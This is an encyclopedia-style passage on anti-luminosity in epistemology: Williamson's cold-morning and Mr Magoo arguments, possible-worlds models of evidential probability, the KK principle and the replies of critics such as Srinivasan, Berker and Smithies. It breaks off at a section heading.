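# Anti-luminosity and uncertainty about what one's own evidence is

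## Knowledge, evidence and evidential probability

Anti-luminosity is the thesis in epistemology that hardly any condition is luminous. A condition is luminous if, whenever it obtains for someone, that person is in a position to know that it obtains. On this view, knowledge itself is not luminous, because people sometimes know something without being in a position to know that they know it. According to many accounts of rational belief, people should believe in proportion to their evidence. But someone who cannot tell what they know may be unable to tell what their evidence is, or how probable it makes a claim.

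In *E = K, but what about R?*, Timothy Williamson, the Oxford philosopher who did most to develop the thesis, describes a zoo visitor who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra. The visitor falsely believes both that he saw a zebra and that he knows he saw one, and he is in no position to correct either mistake. Williamson holds that, conversely, people can know something while in no position to know that they do. This claim is more surprising, and it rests on an argument about the limits of what people can discriminate.

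The general question is whether one can rationally be unsure what one's own evidence supports. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, calls this state higher-order uncertainty. For example, one might be unsure not only whether it will rain tomorrow but also whether to be 50 or 60 per cent confident that it will. If P stands for the rational degrees of confidence, whatever they are, then higher-order uncertainty is rational when, for some claim q and some number t, P(P(q) = t) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Those who deny that it is ever rational accept what Dorst calls Access Internalism, the view that if one should be confident of q to degree t, one should be certain that one should be.

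Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* distinguishes two sources of such uncertainty with an example about emeralds. Someone may be uncertain what the evidence is, for example because they don't know what colour the thirty emeralds they are about to examine will turn out to be. They may also be uncertain what a given body of evidence supports, for example how strongly thirty green emeralds would support the claim that the next one is green. Anti-luminosity bears on the first source, and the model below does not include the second.

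### Evidence and the position to know

Williamson begins with the uses of evidence. We use it to rule out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, good explanations explain it, and we condition on it to work out how probable a hypothesis is. All of these uses require evidence to consist of propositions. The proposition that a knife has the suspect's blood on it may be inconsistent with an alibi, but the knife itself cannot be. The propositions must also be true, since conflict with a falsehood does not refute a hypothesis. True evidence can still mislead. When someone skilfully frames an innocent woman, her fingerprints really are where the police found them, and her guilt really is probable given that they are there.

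In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson proposed that a person's evidence consists of all and only the propositions the person knows, which he abbreviates as E = K. On this view the zoo visitor's evidence does not include the proposition that he saw a zebra, although he thinks it does. The equation is contentious, and this report uses it as a working assumption. Most of the results hold without it because, as Salow observes, the considerations that make it hard to know what one knows also apply directly to evidence. Restricting evidence to what one currently introspects does not obviously help, since one still has to tell what one is introspecting, and Williamson reports that he finds this harder than observing his surroundings. His report proves little, but it shifts some of the burden of proof onto those who assume that the inner world is transparent.

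One is "in a position to know" a truth if one needs only attention and thought to know it. Williamson describes such a truth as "open to one's view", even when one has yet to notice it. Kearl and Willard-Kyle, who quote this description in *Epistemic cans*, think the phrase simply means "can know" and shifts with context. In their example, Albert sits in a windowless study while it rains outside. He can know that it is raining in the sense that he could get up and look, but not in the stricter sense of being able to know it given the evidence he has now. The stricter sense matters for luminosity, because the question there is what a person can tell from their present situation.

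Kearl and Willard-Kyle also point out that being in a position to know each of two things does not guarantee being in a position to know both together. Suppose someone is in a position to know that it is raining but knows that they have not yet formed the belief. Since knowledge requires belief, they are also in a position to know that they do not know it is raining. Yet they are not in a position to know the conjunction "it is raining and I do not know that it is", because knowing the first half would make the second half false. The model avoids this problem by describing someone who has already done all the thinking there is to do.

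### The possible-worlds model

The model comes from epistemic logic, a field that Jaakko Hintikka founded in 1962, and Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, adds probabilities to it. It starts with a set W of worlds, each of them a complete specification of the facts that matter to the case. A proposition is a set of worlds, namely those in which it is true. For each world w there is a set R(w), which contains the worlds that are epistemically possible at w: those in which everything one knows at w is true. One knows p at w just when p is true throughout R(w). Writing Kp for the proposition that one knows p,

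Kp = {w : R(w) ⊆ p}.

Given a description of which worlds are possible from which, this lets us work out everything that one knows, everything that one knows about what one knows, and so on. It would be circular as a definition of knowledge, since R(w) already depends on what one knows. The only constraint so far is that w always belongs to R(w), because only truths can be known and so whatever one knows at w is true at w.

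R(w) is also the strongest proposition that one knows at w, and given E = K it is one's total evidence there. Now add a prior, a probability distribution over the worlds that does not yet take that evidence into account. The evidential probability of p at w is the prior probability of p conditional on R(w):

Prob_w(p) = Prior(p ∩ R(w)) / Prior(R(w)).

Williamson keeps the number of worlds finite and gives each the same prior weight, so the evidential probability of p is the proportion of epistemically possible worlds in which p is true. This choice is tactical, because a surprising result might look rigged if the weights were unequal, or like another paradox of infinity if there were infinitely many worlds.

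Since Kp is a set of worlds, it has an evidential probability like any other proposition. So does the proposition that the evidential probability of p is 0.7. Higher-order probabilities therefore follow from the definitions already given, without special rules.

Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, describes a long row of rods in which an observer using the naked eye can easily tell the first from the last by length, but cannot tell any rod from its neighbours. A simplified case with only three lengths illustrates the model. An observer looks at a single rod, which is short in world x, medium in world y and long in world z. The observer can tell short from long, but neither from medium. Williamson uses three worlds with this pattern to introduce failures of the KK principle, the principle that if one knows something, one knows, or is in a position to know, that one knows it.

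Let p be the proposition that the rod is not long, so p = {x, y}.

| Actual world | Epistemically possible worlds | Probability of p | Does one know p? | Probability that one knows p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (short) | x, y | 1 | yes | 1/2 |
| y (medium) | x, y, z | 2/3 | no | 1/3 |
| z (long) | y, z | 1/2 | no | 0 |

Suppose the rod is short. The epistemically possible worlds are then x and y, and p is true in both, so one knows p. In y, however, one would not know p, because z, where p is false, would also be possible. So Kp is true only in x, which is one of the two possible worlds, and the probability on one's evidence that one knows p is 1/2. One also does not know that one knows p, because y is possible and one does not know p there.

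This result is stronger than the failure of KK alone, because a person can fail to know something that is 99 per cent probable on their evidence. Here the claim "the rod is not long" has probability 1, but the claim "I know that the rod is not long" has probability only 1/2. The evidential probability of p is also uncertain. At x it is 1, but there is an even chance on one's evidence that it is only 2/3. This is higher-order uncertainty in Dorst's sense, and it arises even though the prior is the same in every world.

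Williamson argues that the assumptions work against the gap, in reply to the suspicion that they produce it. By identifying evidence with knowledge, he ties the probability of a claim as closely as he can to what one knows, and a looser connection would leave more room for the two to differ. This is a good reply about the mathematics, but a critic can still deny that the three worlds correctly describe any real observer.

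### Transitivity and the KK principle

KK fails in the example because epistemic possibility is not transitive there. y is possible from x, and z is possible from y, but z is not possible from x. In general, KK holds throughout a model if and only if epistemic possibility in that model is transitive.

For one direction, suppose that transitivity fails, so that there are worlds x, y and z with y in R(x) and z in R(y), but z not in R(x). At x, one trivially knows the proposition R(x). One does not know it at y, because z is possible there and lies outside R(x). Since y is possible at x, one knows R(x) at x without knowing that one knows it.

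For the other direction, suppose that KK fails at x for some proposition p. Then one knows p at x but does not know p at some world y in R(x). Hence p is false at some world z in R(y). Since p is true throughout R(x), z is not in R(x), so R is not transitive.

The result carries over to probability in finite models with equal weights. If KK fails for p, one does not know p in at least one epistemically possible world, and that world's weight makes the probability that one knows p less than 1. If KK holds and one knows p, the probability that one knows p is 1. In these models, KK is therefore equivalent to the claim that if p has evidential probability 1, one's evidence makes it certain that p has evidential probability 1. This is Dorst's Access Internalism restricted to the case where t is 1.

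### Positive and negative access

Salow states the corresponding principles for evidence. Positive access says that if a proposition is part of one's evidence, one's evidence entails that it is. Negative access says that if a proposition is not part of one's evidence, one's evidence entails that it is not. In the model a proposition is part of one's evidence at w when it is true throughout R(w), and the two principles then have a simple form:

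- Positive access holds when, for every world x in R(w), R(x) ⊆ R(w).
- Negative access holds when, for every world x in R(w), R(w) ⊆ R(x).

The first condition is transitivity again, so under E = K positive access and KK are equivalent. Negative access is stronger, because it implies positive access. Suppose it holds and x is in R(w). Then R(w) ⊆ R(x). Since w is in R(w), w is also in R(x), and applying the principle again gives R(x) ⊆ R(w), which is positive access. So when both principles hold, one has exactly the same evidence in every world that is possible for one. The worlds are divided into separate cells, forming a partition, and one can tell from one's evidence which cell one is in.

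The zoo case breaks the pattern differently from the rod case. If the animal is a zebra, then on Williamson's view the visitor can know that it is, and only the zebra world is epistemically possible for him. If it is a painted mule, both worlds are. Positive access still holds, because epistemic possibility is still transitive. Negative access fails, because in the mule world "this is a zebra" is not part of the visitor's evidence, but his evidence does not rule out that it is. Salow discusses a case with the same structure, involving a red wall and a white wall under red light, but denies that it is a genuine counterexample. He defends both principles because otherwise, he argues, people could steer their own inquiries towards the answers they want.

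Williamson has a further argument against negative access that does not involve error. Suppose an animal takes in information through several senses. To register that p is missing from its evidence, it would have to search all its evidence without finding p, and a search takes time. Perhaps it waits five minutes for a signal that it has found p and then gives up. During those minutes p is not part of its evidence, but for all it knows the signal is still on its way. Human memory sometimes works like this, for example when we try to recall a name, and it seems harsh to call the animal irrational for being slow.

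One can use the same model without taking a side on E = K. In Dorst's prior frames, a set of worlds, a relation and a prior play the same roles, but the relation links each world to the worlds compatible with one's evidence there, whatever evidence turns out to be. Dorst does not require the evidence to be true.

### Logical omniscience

The model treats the person as logically omniscient, which human beings plainly are not. First, because propositions are sets of worlds, sentences true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, so anyone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 also knows Fermat's Last Theorem. Second, because a person knows whatever is true throughout R(w), someone who knows some premises also knows everything that follows from them, even without deducing it. A few philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker, are inclined to defend this assumption as literally true. Williamson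 treats it as an extreme idealization, like representing planets as points in physics.

He thinks it harmless for his purpose because, if even a perfect reasoner can have evidence that badly misleads them about what they know, ordinary people will not avoid the problem by reasoning less well. The observer of the rod is limited by eyesight rather than logic, and as he puts it, "bad logic cannot compensate for bad eyesight".

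This justifies using the model to show that the phenomenon can occur, but not treating it as a complete account of higher-order uncertainty. Dorst describes a sleep-deprived person who has solved a mathematical problem and is fairly confident that the answer is 427, but then hears from a teaching assistant, who is mistaken, that this is far off. That person may well wonder what their evidence supports, but the model cannot represent this doubt because its reasoner is logically omniscient and so already certain of every mathematical truth.

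## The anti-luminosity argument

The rod model shows what follows if an observer can know something without being in a position to know that they know it, but not that real observers are like this. In chapter 4 of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson argues that they are, using the example of a cold morning. He picks feeling cold because it seems as good a candidate for a luminous condition as any. If someone can feel cold without being in a position to know it, then conditions further from immediate experience, such as what one's evidence includes, are unlikely to be luminous either.

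### The cold morning

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends as closely as she can to whether she feels cold. Her sensations change so gradually that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next, and her confidence that she feels cold falls just as gradually. Number the milliseconds from 0 at dawn to n at noon. If the morning lasts six hours, n is 21.6 million. Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, sets out the argument in five premises, which come to this:

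1. Dawn: at moment 0 she feels cold.
2. Noon: at moment n she does not feel cold.
3. Luminosity: if she feels cold at moment i, she is in a position to know at moment i that she does.
4. Attention: if she is in a position to know at moment i that she feels cold, she knows it.
5. Margin for error: if she knows at moment i that she feels cold, she feels cold at moment i + 1.

She feels cold at moment 0. By luminosity and attention she knows that she does, so by the margin premise she still feels cold at moment 1. The same reasoning implies that she feels cold at moment 2 and, after 21.6 million steps, that she feels cold at noon. But she feels hot at noon.

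At least one premise must therefore be false. The dawn, noon and attention premises describe the case, although one might object to the attention premise that nobody can settle a question in a millisecond. Berker answers this objection by making the steps longer while keeping their number the same, and by letting the feeling change in small jumps so that it stays constant while the woman considers it. That leaves luminosity and the margin premise. Williamson keeps the margin premise and concludes that at some moment the woman feels cold without being in a position to know it.

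The argument also applies to conditions other than feeling cold. It requires only a series of cases that starts where a condition obtains, ends where it does not, and changes too gradually for the person to detect each step. A pain can subside this way, and two words that mean the same to a speaker can gradually come to differ in meaning. Williamson allows that trivial conditions, which obtain always or never, may be luminous, but if the argument works, hardly any others are.

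### Why it is not a sorites

The anti-luminosity argument moves by millions of tiny steps to an absurd conclusion, so it looks like the sorites paradox, in which taking away one grain at a time seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. The sorites premise for the cold morning would be "if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next". Together with the premise that she feels cold at dawn, it implies that she feels cold at noon, so something is wrong with it whatever one thinks about knowledge. One critic, Wong, derived the margin premise from this sorites premise and the fact that only truths can be known, and concluded that the margin premise is no better. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, replies that a bad argument for a premise does not discredit the premise if there is a better argument for it.

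The margin premise is much weaker than the sorites premise. Suppose that "feels cold" has a sharp boundary, so that the woman feels cold just when she has at least 100 units of some sensation, and that she last has that many at moment k. The sorites premise is then false at k. The margin premise can still be true throughout, since at k it requires only that she not know that she feels cold. If she knows it at every moment before k and at no moment from k onwards, every instance of the margin premise holds, and no contradiction follows unless we also assume luminosity.

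This answers one objection to the margin premise but gives no reason to believe it. Many people find the premise obvious, but Berker warns against relying on that, because "one hair can't make the difference between being bald and not bald" seems obvious too. A defender of luminosity, or luminist, could just as well say that luminosity is obvious and reject the margin premise. Williamson therefore needs independent support for the premise, and he looks for it in the idea that knowledge requires reliability.

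### Safety for outright belief

He expresses that idea as a safety requirement: one knows that a condition obtains only if there is no sufficiently similar case in which one falsely believes that it does. In Srinivasan's example, a man looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, but a prankster has put up a screen outside that shows an image of rain. The man does not know that it is raining, because he would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped.

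A few philosophers reject safety, offering cases in which someone seems to know something that they falsely believe in a similar case. Berker, although a luminist, finds these unconvincing, because either the person does not clearly know or the two cases are not clearly similar. He objects instead that safety does not imply the margin premise. Safety rules out false belief in nearby cases, while the margin premise rules out falsity in those cases whether or not anyone believes it. A blog post, *Luminosity Everywhere* (2006), makes the same point by saying that Williamson needs true belief in all the cases near a case of knowledge, when safety would be equally satisfied by disbelief. The woman might stop believing that she feels cold at the very moment she stops feeling cold. She would then never have a false belief, and she could know that she feels cold right up to that moment.

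To close the gap, Srinivasan assumes that when we believe something in one situation, we have some disposition to believe it in very similar situations. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999, even if on some occasion they happen not to. This is weaker than assuming that if the woman believes at one moment that she feels cold, she believes it at the next. That stronger assumption is a sorites premise, and it is false, since she believes it at dawn and not at noon. On Srinivasan's assumption, if the woman believes at moment i that she feels cold, there is a similar possible case, perhaps not an actual one, in which she has exactly the sensations she will have at moment i + 1 and still believes that she feels cold.

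The margin premise follows. Suppose she knows at moment i that she feels cold. In that similar possible case she also believes that she feels cold, so by safety her belief is true there. Her sensations in that case are the ones she actually has at moment i + 1, so she feels cold at moment i + 1.

Berker considers a version of this assumption and objects that applying it repeatedly would lead to a being who feels extremely hot but believes that she feels cold. He doubts that such a being is possible. Srinivasan answers that similarity is not transitive, so the case at the end of such a chain may be very unlike the cold morning. The person in it might have undergone prolonged psychological priming, or accepted a philosophical theory that made her systematically distrust her own inclinations about how she feels. Such a person seems odd but possible, and her case is too unlike an ordinary morning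 to threaten what anyone knows on one.

Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, thinks the argument is stronger without the margin premise. At her last cold moment, the woman truly believes that she feels cold, but her belief could easily have outlasted the feeling by a millisecond, so it is unsafe. This refutes the claim that careful introspection always gives safe beliefs about one's feelings, whether or not knowledge requires safety.

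### Beliefs that the feeling helps to constitute

Appealing to the disposition just described assumes that a feeling and the belief about it can occur without each other. Many luminists deny this. According to Barz, Weatherson's *Luminous Margins* (2004) was the first paper to state the objection explicitly. It suggests that the same brain state might be both the feeling and the belief about it. Berker suggests that feeling cold may be response-dependent, which would mean that what it is to feel cold depends partly on what one believes about it. Suppose that anyone who has done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold believes they feel cold if and only if they do. Then there is no possible case in which the attentive woman has the sensations of moment k + 1, when she no longer feels cold, and believes that she feels cold. The derivation from safety therefore fails at the boundary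 between feeling cold and not feeling cold, where Williamson needs it.

Williamson anticipated this, and his main defence uses degrees of confidence. He defines someone's confidence in a claim as how far they rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do, which can differ from the odds at which they would bet. In his example, Lottie holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery and bets as if her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing. Yet if she does not rely at all on the claim that it will lose, her confidence in that claim is zero. Under the stricter safety condition, one knows that a condition obtains only if it also obtains in every sufficiently similar case in which one's confidence that it does is at most slightly lower.

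In Barz's illustration, belief requires a confidence of at least 0.8. At her last cold moment, the woman's confidence that she feels cold is 0.8, so she correctly believes it. A millisecond later her confidence is 0.7999, and she neither feels cold nor believes that she does, just as the constitutive view requires. But she still relies almost as heavily on the claim that she feels cold, which is now false, so by the stricter condition she did not know a millisecond earlier that she felt cold. A commenter on the 2006 blog post gave much the same answer, arguing that Williamson need not worry about a sudden switch from belief to disbelief because he stipulates that her confidence declines gradually.

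To reach the margin premise, Srinivasan adds another disposition, which is to have similar confidence in similar situations. Unlike the earlier disposition, this one is compatible with a perfect match between feeling and belief.

### Is the stricter condition too strict?

Most luminists who respond to this defence attack the stricter condition. Berker measures feelings of cold in imaginary units, "freezons". His subject has 50 freezons at dawn and −50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold rises and falls exactly with them. She believes that she feels cold exactly when she does feel cold. Her beliefs seem as reliable as beliefs could be, but the stricter condition implies that at some point she feels cold without knowing it. Srinivasan quotes another critic, Ramachandran, who calls this result "daft".

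Srinivasan replies with the example of a man called Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full equals the fraction that is full, and he believes that it is at least half full exactly when it is. When the glass is a fifth full, Henry is 20 per cent confident that it is at least half full, which any ordinary observer can see is wrong. Confidence can therefore track an amount perfectly but be a poor guide to whether the amount has passed a threshold.

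Srinivasan's better test case is Henrietta, who watches glasses drain. Henrietta's confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near zero until the glass is almost half empty, reaches 80 per cent exactly at half, and soon afterwards reaches 100 per cent. Belief requires 80 per cent confidence, so her beliefs are always right. But when the glass is 49 per cent empty, she is 79 per cent confident of something false. If she were making several independent decisions that depended on it, she would act on the falsehood in some of them. Srinivasan concludes that at the halfway point Henrietta does not yet know that the glass is at least half empty. She supports this with the case of a woman who looks at a row of real barns with a row of fake barns behind it. The woman believes with 70 per cent confidence that the first row is barns, and her 69 per cent confidence that the second row is barns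 falls just short of belief. It would be odd to say she knows that the first row is barns.

Henry's case refutes the charge that the condition condemns a perfect reasoner. Henrietta's case is harder, and the verdict on her depends on whether almost believing a nearby falsehood is as damaging as believing it. The barn case makes that plausible, but a luminist who doesn't share the intuition about it has little other reason to agree. It is also not obvious what 79 per cent reliance on a premise amounts to once one separates it from betting odds. Goldstein and Waxman (2021), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, complain that philosophers have said too little about this notion of confidence.

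Vogel, another luminist, prefers a weaker safety condition, which requires only that no nearby belief be false and so allows nearby beliefs that are neither true nor false. This matters if there is a stretch of the morning when it is neither true nor false that the woman feels cold. He imagines a baseball umpire who gets every clear pitch right but sometimes calls a ball on a pitch that is too close to settle even on replay, and he holds that the umpire still knows about the clear ones. Srinivasan has the opposite intuition, and she can point to one of Vogel's own examples. Someone is about to draw a colour chip from an urn of red and borderline red chips, and believes that it will be red. Vogel agrees that they do not know this, even if the chip turns out to be perfectly red.

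Berker also warns that demanding perfect reliability leads to scepticism, but he seems wrong about what the condition demands. The woman can know that she feels cold at dawn, and for most of the time she feels cold, because she also feels cold in all the similar cases. Even Henry knows that a nearly full glass is at least half full.

### Creatures like us

Srinivasan allows that other creatures could escape the argument. If Henrietta's confidence jumped from zero to 80 per cent at the exact moment the glass became half empty, the condition would be luminous for her. Similarly, a woman whose confidence dropped sharply at the moment she stopped feeling cold would be in a position to know that she felt cold whenever she did. The support for the margin premise is therefore partly empirical, because it depends on the fact that human confidence does not change so abruptly. Berker himself notes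 that physical systems are rarely so discontinuous. Some luminists think they need only describe a possible being for whom feelings are luminous. Srinivasan replies that no one disputed the possibility of such beings, and that the interesting question is whether feelings are luminous for us.

Srinivasan does not claim that the argument compels everyone. Williamson admits that judgements about which cases are similar depend partly on judgements about what people know, and Cohen objects that this makes the reasoning circular. Srinivasan accepts the dependence, but thinks the circularity is vicious only for someone already prepared to deny that two feelings a millisecond apart are similar.

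A luminist can also appeal to the basis of the belief. While the woman feels cold, her belief that she does might rest on the feeling itself. If she believed it without feeling cold, her belief would have to rest on something else, so the false belief would not be relevantly similar to the true one. In *Disjunctive Luminosity*, Johnson (2021) argues that the anti-luminosity argument depends on a particular way of making safety relative to a belief's basis. Srinivasan regards this appeal to bases as an easy but unconvincing reply. It also causes a problem for beliefs about the external world. If a real barn and a fake one always provide different bases for belief, fake barns nearby could never prevent anyone from knowing that they are looking at a barn.

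A more radical position is that self-knowledge is not a cognitive achievement at all, and that our knowing about a feeling is part of the concept of a feeling. Srinivasan points out that philosophers often designed such accounts to secure luminosity, so the accounts lend it little independent support. She also suspects that the dispute with this position is partly about the word "knowledge", since Williamson applies it only to something a person could fail to achieve.

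### Two ways of keeping experience transparent

Barz accepts the stricter safety condition and still thinks some beliefs about experience are luminous. He relies on what David Chalmers calls direct phenomenal concepts, which contain the experience they refer to, much as a quotation contains the words it refers to. At her last cold moment, the woman can think "I am undergoing *this*", using a concept that has her present sensation as a part. A millisecond later that sensation is gone and she can no longer form the concept, so she can't mistakenly apply it to her new sensation, or even be fairly confident that it applies.

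Barz worries that this success may be empty. Someone who puts a hand on top of their head and says "I am this tall" cannot be wrong, but they learn nothing about their height. He replies that one cannot have an experience without some idea of what it is like, so the belief about the experience is never empty in that way. Even if he is right, his defence covers only the condition of undergoing one exact sensation. Feeling cold covers a range of sensations, and at the edge of the range the woman has to decide whether her present sensation still counts as feeling cold. Barz himself says that "I currently undergo a feeling of cold" lacks the double guarantee of safety and infallibility.

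In *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, Smithies distinguishes two senses of being in a position to know. Someone is in an epistemic position to know something if they meet all the epistemic conditions for knowing it, including having justification to believe it. They are in a doxastic position to know it if they can also use that justification. Suppose someone's experience represents an exact shade, red-48. On his view, they have justification to believe that it represents red-48. But they would have believed this just as readily if it had represented red-47 or red-49, so they cannot turn the justification into a justified belief.

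Smithies concedes that Williamson's argument may work for doxastic positions, but he says there is no gradual series of close cases for epistemic positions. On his view, two cases are epistemically close only if one's evidence in them is nearly the same, and at the boundary the woman's evidence differs radically even though she responds to it in the same way. Smithies thereby protects an ideal but concedes that the woman may be unable to live up to it. At her last cold moment, she is still not in a position to know that she feels cold, in the sense that luminosity involves, because more attention and thought would not help her.

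Smithies's reply still does not make evidence transparent if evidence is knowledge. States such as seeing or knowing that something is so require the right causal connection to the world, and he argues that one cannot always tell, even in his idealised sense, whether that connection is there. Because he holds that all evidence is transparent, he concludes, contrary to Williamson, that it must come from states that do not guarantee truth, such as seeming to see something.

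### Does the argument reach belief itself?

*Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (De Rizzo 2025) grants for the sake of argument that Srinivasan's defence works for feelings, and asks whether it also works for beliefs. The claim under attack is now "whenever she believes that she feels cold, she is in a position to know that she believes it". Many philosophers think that people find out what they believe by considering the world rather than themselves. On this view, I find out whether I believe that it will rain by asking whether it will rain. Others hold that believing something partly consists in believing that one believes it. De Rizzo thinks views like these suggest a tight connection between confidence in a claim and confidence that one believes it, and describes two forms this connection could take.

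In the first, one is completely confident that one believes a claim as soon as one's confidence in it reaches the threshold for belief, and has no such confidence below the threshold. This is the discontinuity that Srinivasan said would restore luminosity. De Rizzo finds it implausible for feeling cold but less so for higher-order belief. For example, you might see someone approaching across an Oxford street, and at a certain moment it strikes you that it is Timothy Williamson. There seems to be no period during which you are only partly confident that you believe it is him.

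In the second, one's confidence that one believes a claim always equals one's confidence in the claim itself. De Rizzo compares this to a device that displays whatever a thermometer measures as the temperature rises. The device is never wrong, and it would be perverse to call it unreliable just because the reading is about to change.

The second form is open to Srinivasan's objection about Henry. If belief requires 80 per cent confidence, someone who is 79 per cent confident that it will rain doesn't believe that it will, but they will be 79 per cent confident that they do. De Rizzo's device reports a temperature, whereas knowing whether one believes something requires knowing whether one's confidence has passed a threshold. If a device's reported confidence that the temperature had passed a threshold matched how close the temperature was to it, the device would report near certainty just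 before the threshold was passed. The first form avoids this objection, so the case for luminous belief depends on whether people's confidence that they believe something really jumps. De Rizzo cites experiments in which people's confidence that they have classified a stimulus correctly correlates with how well they discriminate, and he calls the support defeasible. One would expect such a correlation whether or not there is a jump.

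Evidence need not be luminous even if belief is, because someone who can always tell what they believe may still be unable to tell which of their beliefs are knowledge.

### "My evidence includes p"

Let p be the proposition that the woman feels cold. Her evidence includes p at dawn but not at noon, since p is false by then. In between, whatever puts p into her evidence weakens by imperceptible steps. Suppose that "my evidence includes p" is luminous. Then whenever her evidence includes p, she knows that it does, and by the corresponding margin premise it still includes p a moment later. Repeating this step implies that her evidence includes p at noon, which contradicts the case. So at some moment her evidence includes p but she is not in a position to know that it does. If evidence is knowledge, at that moment she knows that she feels cold without being in a position to know that she knows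 it.

The constitutive objection has much less force here. It is fairly natural to think that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are constitutively connected, but much less natural to think that a proposition belongs to one's evidence because one believes that it does, particularly if belonging requires truth and reliability. In *Anti-luminosity*, Ramachandran concludes that Williamson's argument about feeling cold fails, but offers a counterexample to the luminosity of knowing.

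Berker suggests that, even if no condition is luminous, there may be conditions that one is always in a position to believe justifiably, if not to know, when they obtain. Smithies argues that a version of this claim fails too, at least for doxastic positions. Suppose that one can always justifiably believe that a condition obtains when it does, and that it does not when it does not. A justified belief that it obtains must then be true. If it were false, one could also justifiably believe that the condition does not obtain, and so justifiably believe a contradiction. The condition itself justifies the belief. Since a justified belief has to be sensitive to what justifies it, it needs a margin for error, as knowledge does.

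The principle that whenever one's evidence includes p, it is at least 90 per cent probable on one's evidence that it does, also fails in a simple model. No margin premise applies to high probability directly, because a claim can be highly probable and false. Number a thousand equally weighted cases from coldest to hottest, and let p be true in cases 1 to 500, the cold ones. Suppose the woman can place her own case to within ten steps, so that in case 300 the epistemically possible cases are 290 to 310. Her evidence includes p as long as all the possible cases are cold, which holds up to case 490. In case 490, the possible cases are 480 to 500, and her evidence includes p in 11 of these 21. So p has probability 1, but the probability that her evidence includes p is only 11/21, or about 52 per cent. That probability is below 90 per cent in every case from 483 to 490.

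Unequal weights could raise the probability at case 490, but they would not solve the problem. As long as neighbouring cases leave open nearly the same possibilities with nearly the same weights, the probability cannot fall far from one case to the next. If it were 90 per cent at case 490, it would still be close to 90 per cent at case 491, where her evidence no longer includes p. So if the probability were high whenever her evidence included p, it would also be high in some cases where her evidence did not include p.

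The high probability is not luminous either. With equal weights, in each case up to 482 it is at least 90 per cent probable that her evidence includes p, but she knows that it is this probable only in cases up to 472.

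## Knowing without being able to know that one knows

Positive access fails for the woman on the cold morning, who cannot tell that she has a certain piece of evidence. The zoo visitor cannot tell that he lacks a piece of evidence, so he is a counterexample to negative access. The usual argument against positive access relies on the limits of what people can discriminate, while the argument against negative access relies on the fact that our senses sometimes mislead us without warning. Rejecting positive access requires rejecting negative access too, but not the reverse, and much of the debate about KK is over whether to reject only negative access.

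### The distant tree

In chapter 5 of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson argues against KK with the example of Mr Magoo, who is looking at a tree some way off. The tree is 666 inches tall. Magoo can judge its height only roughly, and there is no number of inches that he knows to be its height. He does know that it is not 0 inches tall, because he can see it. He has also thought about how good his eyesight is, and he knows that he cannot tell a tree from one an inch taller or shorter. The argument has four premises:

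1. Start: Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. Known margin: for each number i, Magoo knows that he cannot rule out a height of i inches if the true height is i + 1 inches.
3. Closure: Magoo knows whatever follows from the things he knows about the case.
4. KK: if Magoo knows something about the tree's height, he knows that he knows it.

Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, and by KK he knows that he knows this. He also knows that if the tree is 1 inch tall, he does not know that it is not 0 inches tall. It follows that the tree is not 1 inch tall, so by closure he knows that too. He can repeat this reasoning for 2 inches, and after 666 steps he knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall. But the tree is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood.

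Williamson rejects KK. For a counterexample, suppose that Magoo's eyesight always leaves open every height within ten inches of the true one. He then knows that the tree is not 655 inches tall. But for all he knows it is 665 inches tall, and if it were, he could not rule out 655. So he does not know that he knows that the tree is not 655 inches tall. He does know that he knows that it is not 0 inches tall, but each further "he knows that" requires another ten inches of margin, and adding the 67th makes the claim false.

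Some philosophers think that limits of this kind solve the paradox of the surprise examination. A teacher announces a surprise exam some time next term. The pupils argue that it cannot be on the last day, because by then they would expect it. With the last day ruled out, they rule out the day before in the same way, and so on back to the first day. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains that the pupils need a further layer of knowledge about their own knowledge for each day they rule out. This would explain why the reasoning seems good for the last day, doubtful a few days earlier and hopeless by the tenth step.

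### Resisting the tree argument

Rejecting closure is an unpromising way to resist the argument. Closure is unrealistic as a general principle, but, as Williamson notes in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, one can assume just the inferences a case needs. Each of Magoo's inferences is short, and we can suppose that he has made it.

Other critics reject the safety requirement behind margins for error. In an example from Neta and Rohrbaugh, someone drinks a glass of pure water next to a person who has just won the lottery. Had that person lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into the water. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, although the belief could easily have been false. The case is disputable, however, and it gives no positive reason to accept KK.

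The known-margin premise has drawn more criticism. It is stronger than the margin premise in the cold-morning argument, because Magoo has to know about his own margin. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, object that the argument treats distinct things as the same, and *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) finds an ambiguity in its key premise. One way to develop these objections is to separate what Magoo sees from what he infers. If the premise is about eyesight alone, it is plausible, but Magoo infers that the tree is not 1 inch tall, so he cannot apply the premise to that result. If the premise covers knowledge from any source, the argument works, but Magoo's familiarity with his eyesight may not be enough for him to know the premise.

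Williamson's side can answer that Magoo's eyes are his only source of information about the tree, and that thinking about them will not improve his eyesight. This seems right about measurement. But a defender of KK holds that reflecting on what one knows can be informative, so the answer will not persuade them unless there is another reason to doubt KK.

### The red wall

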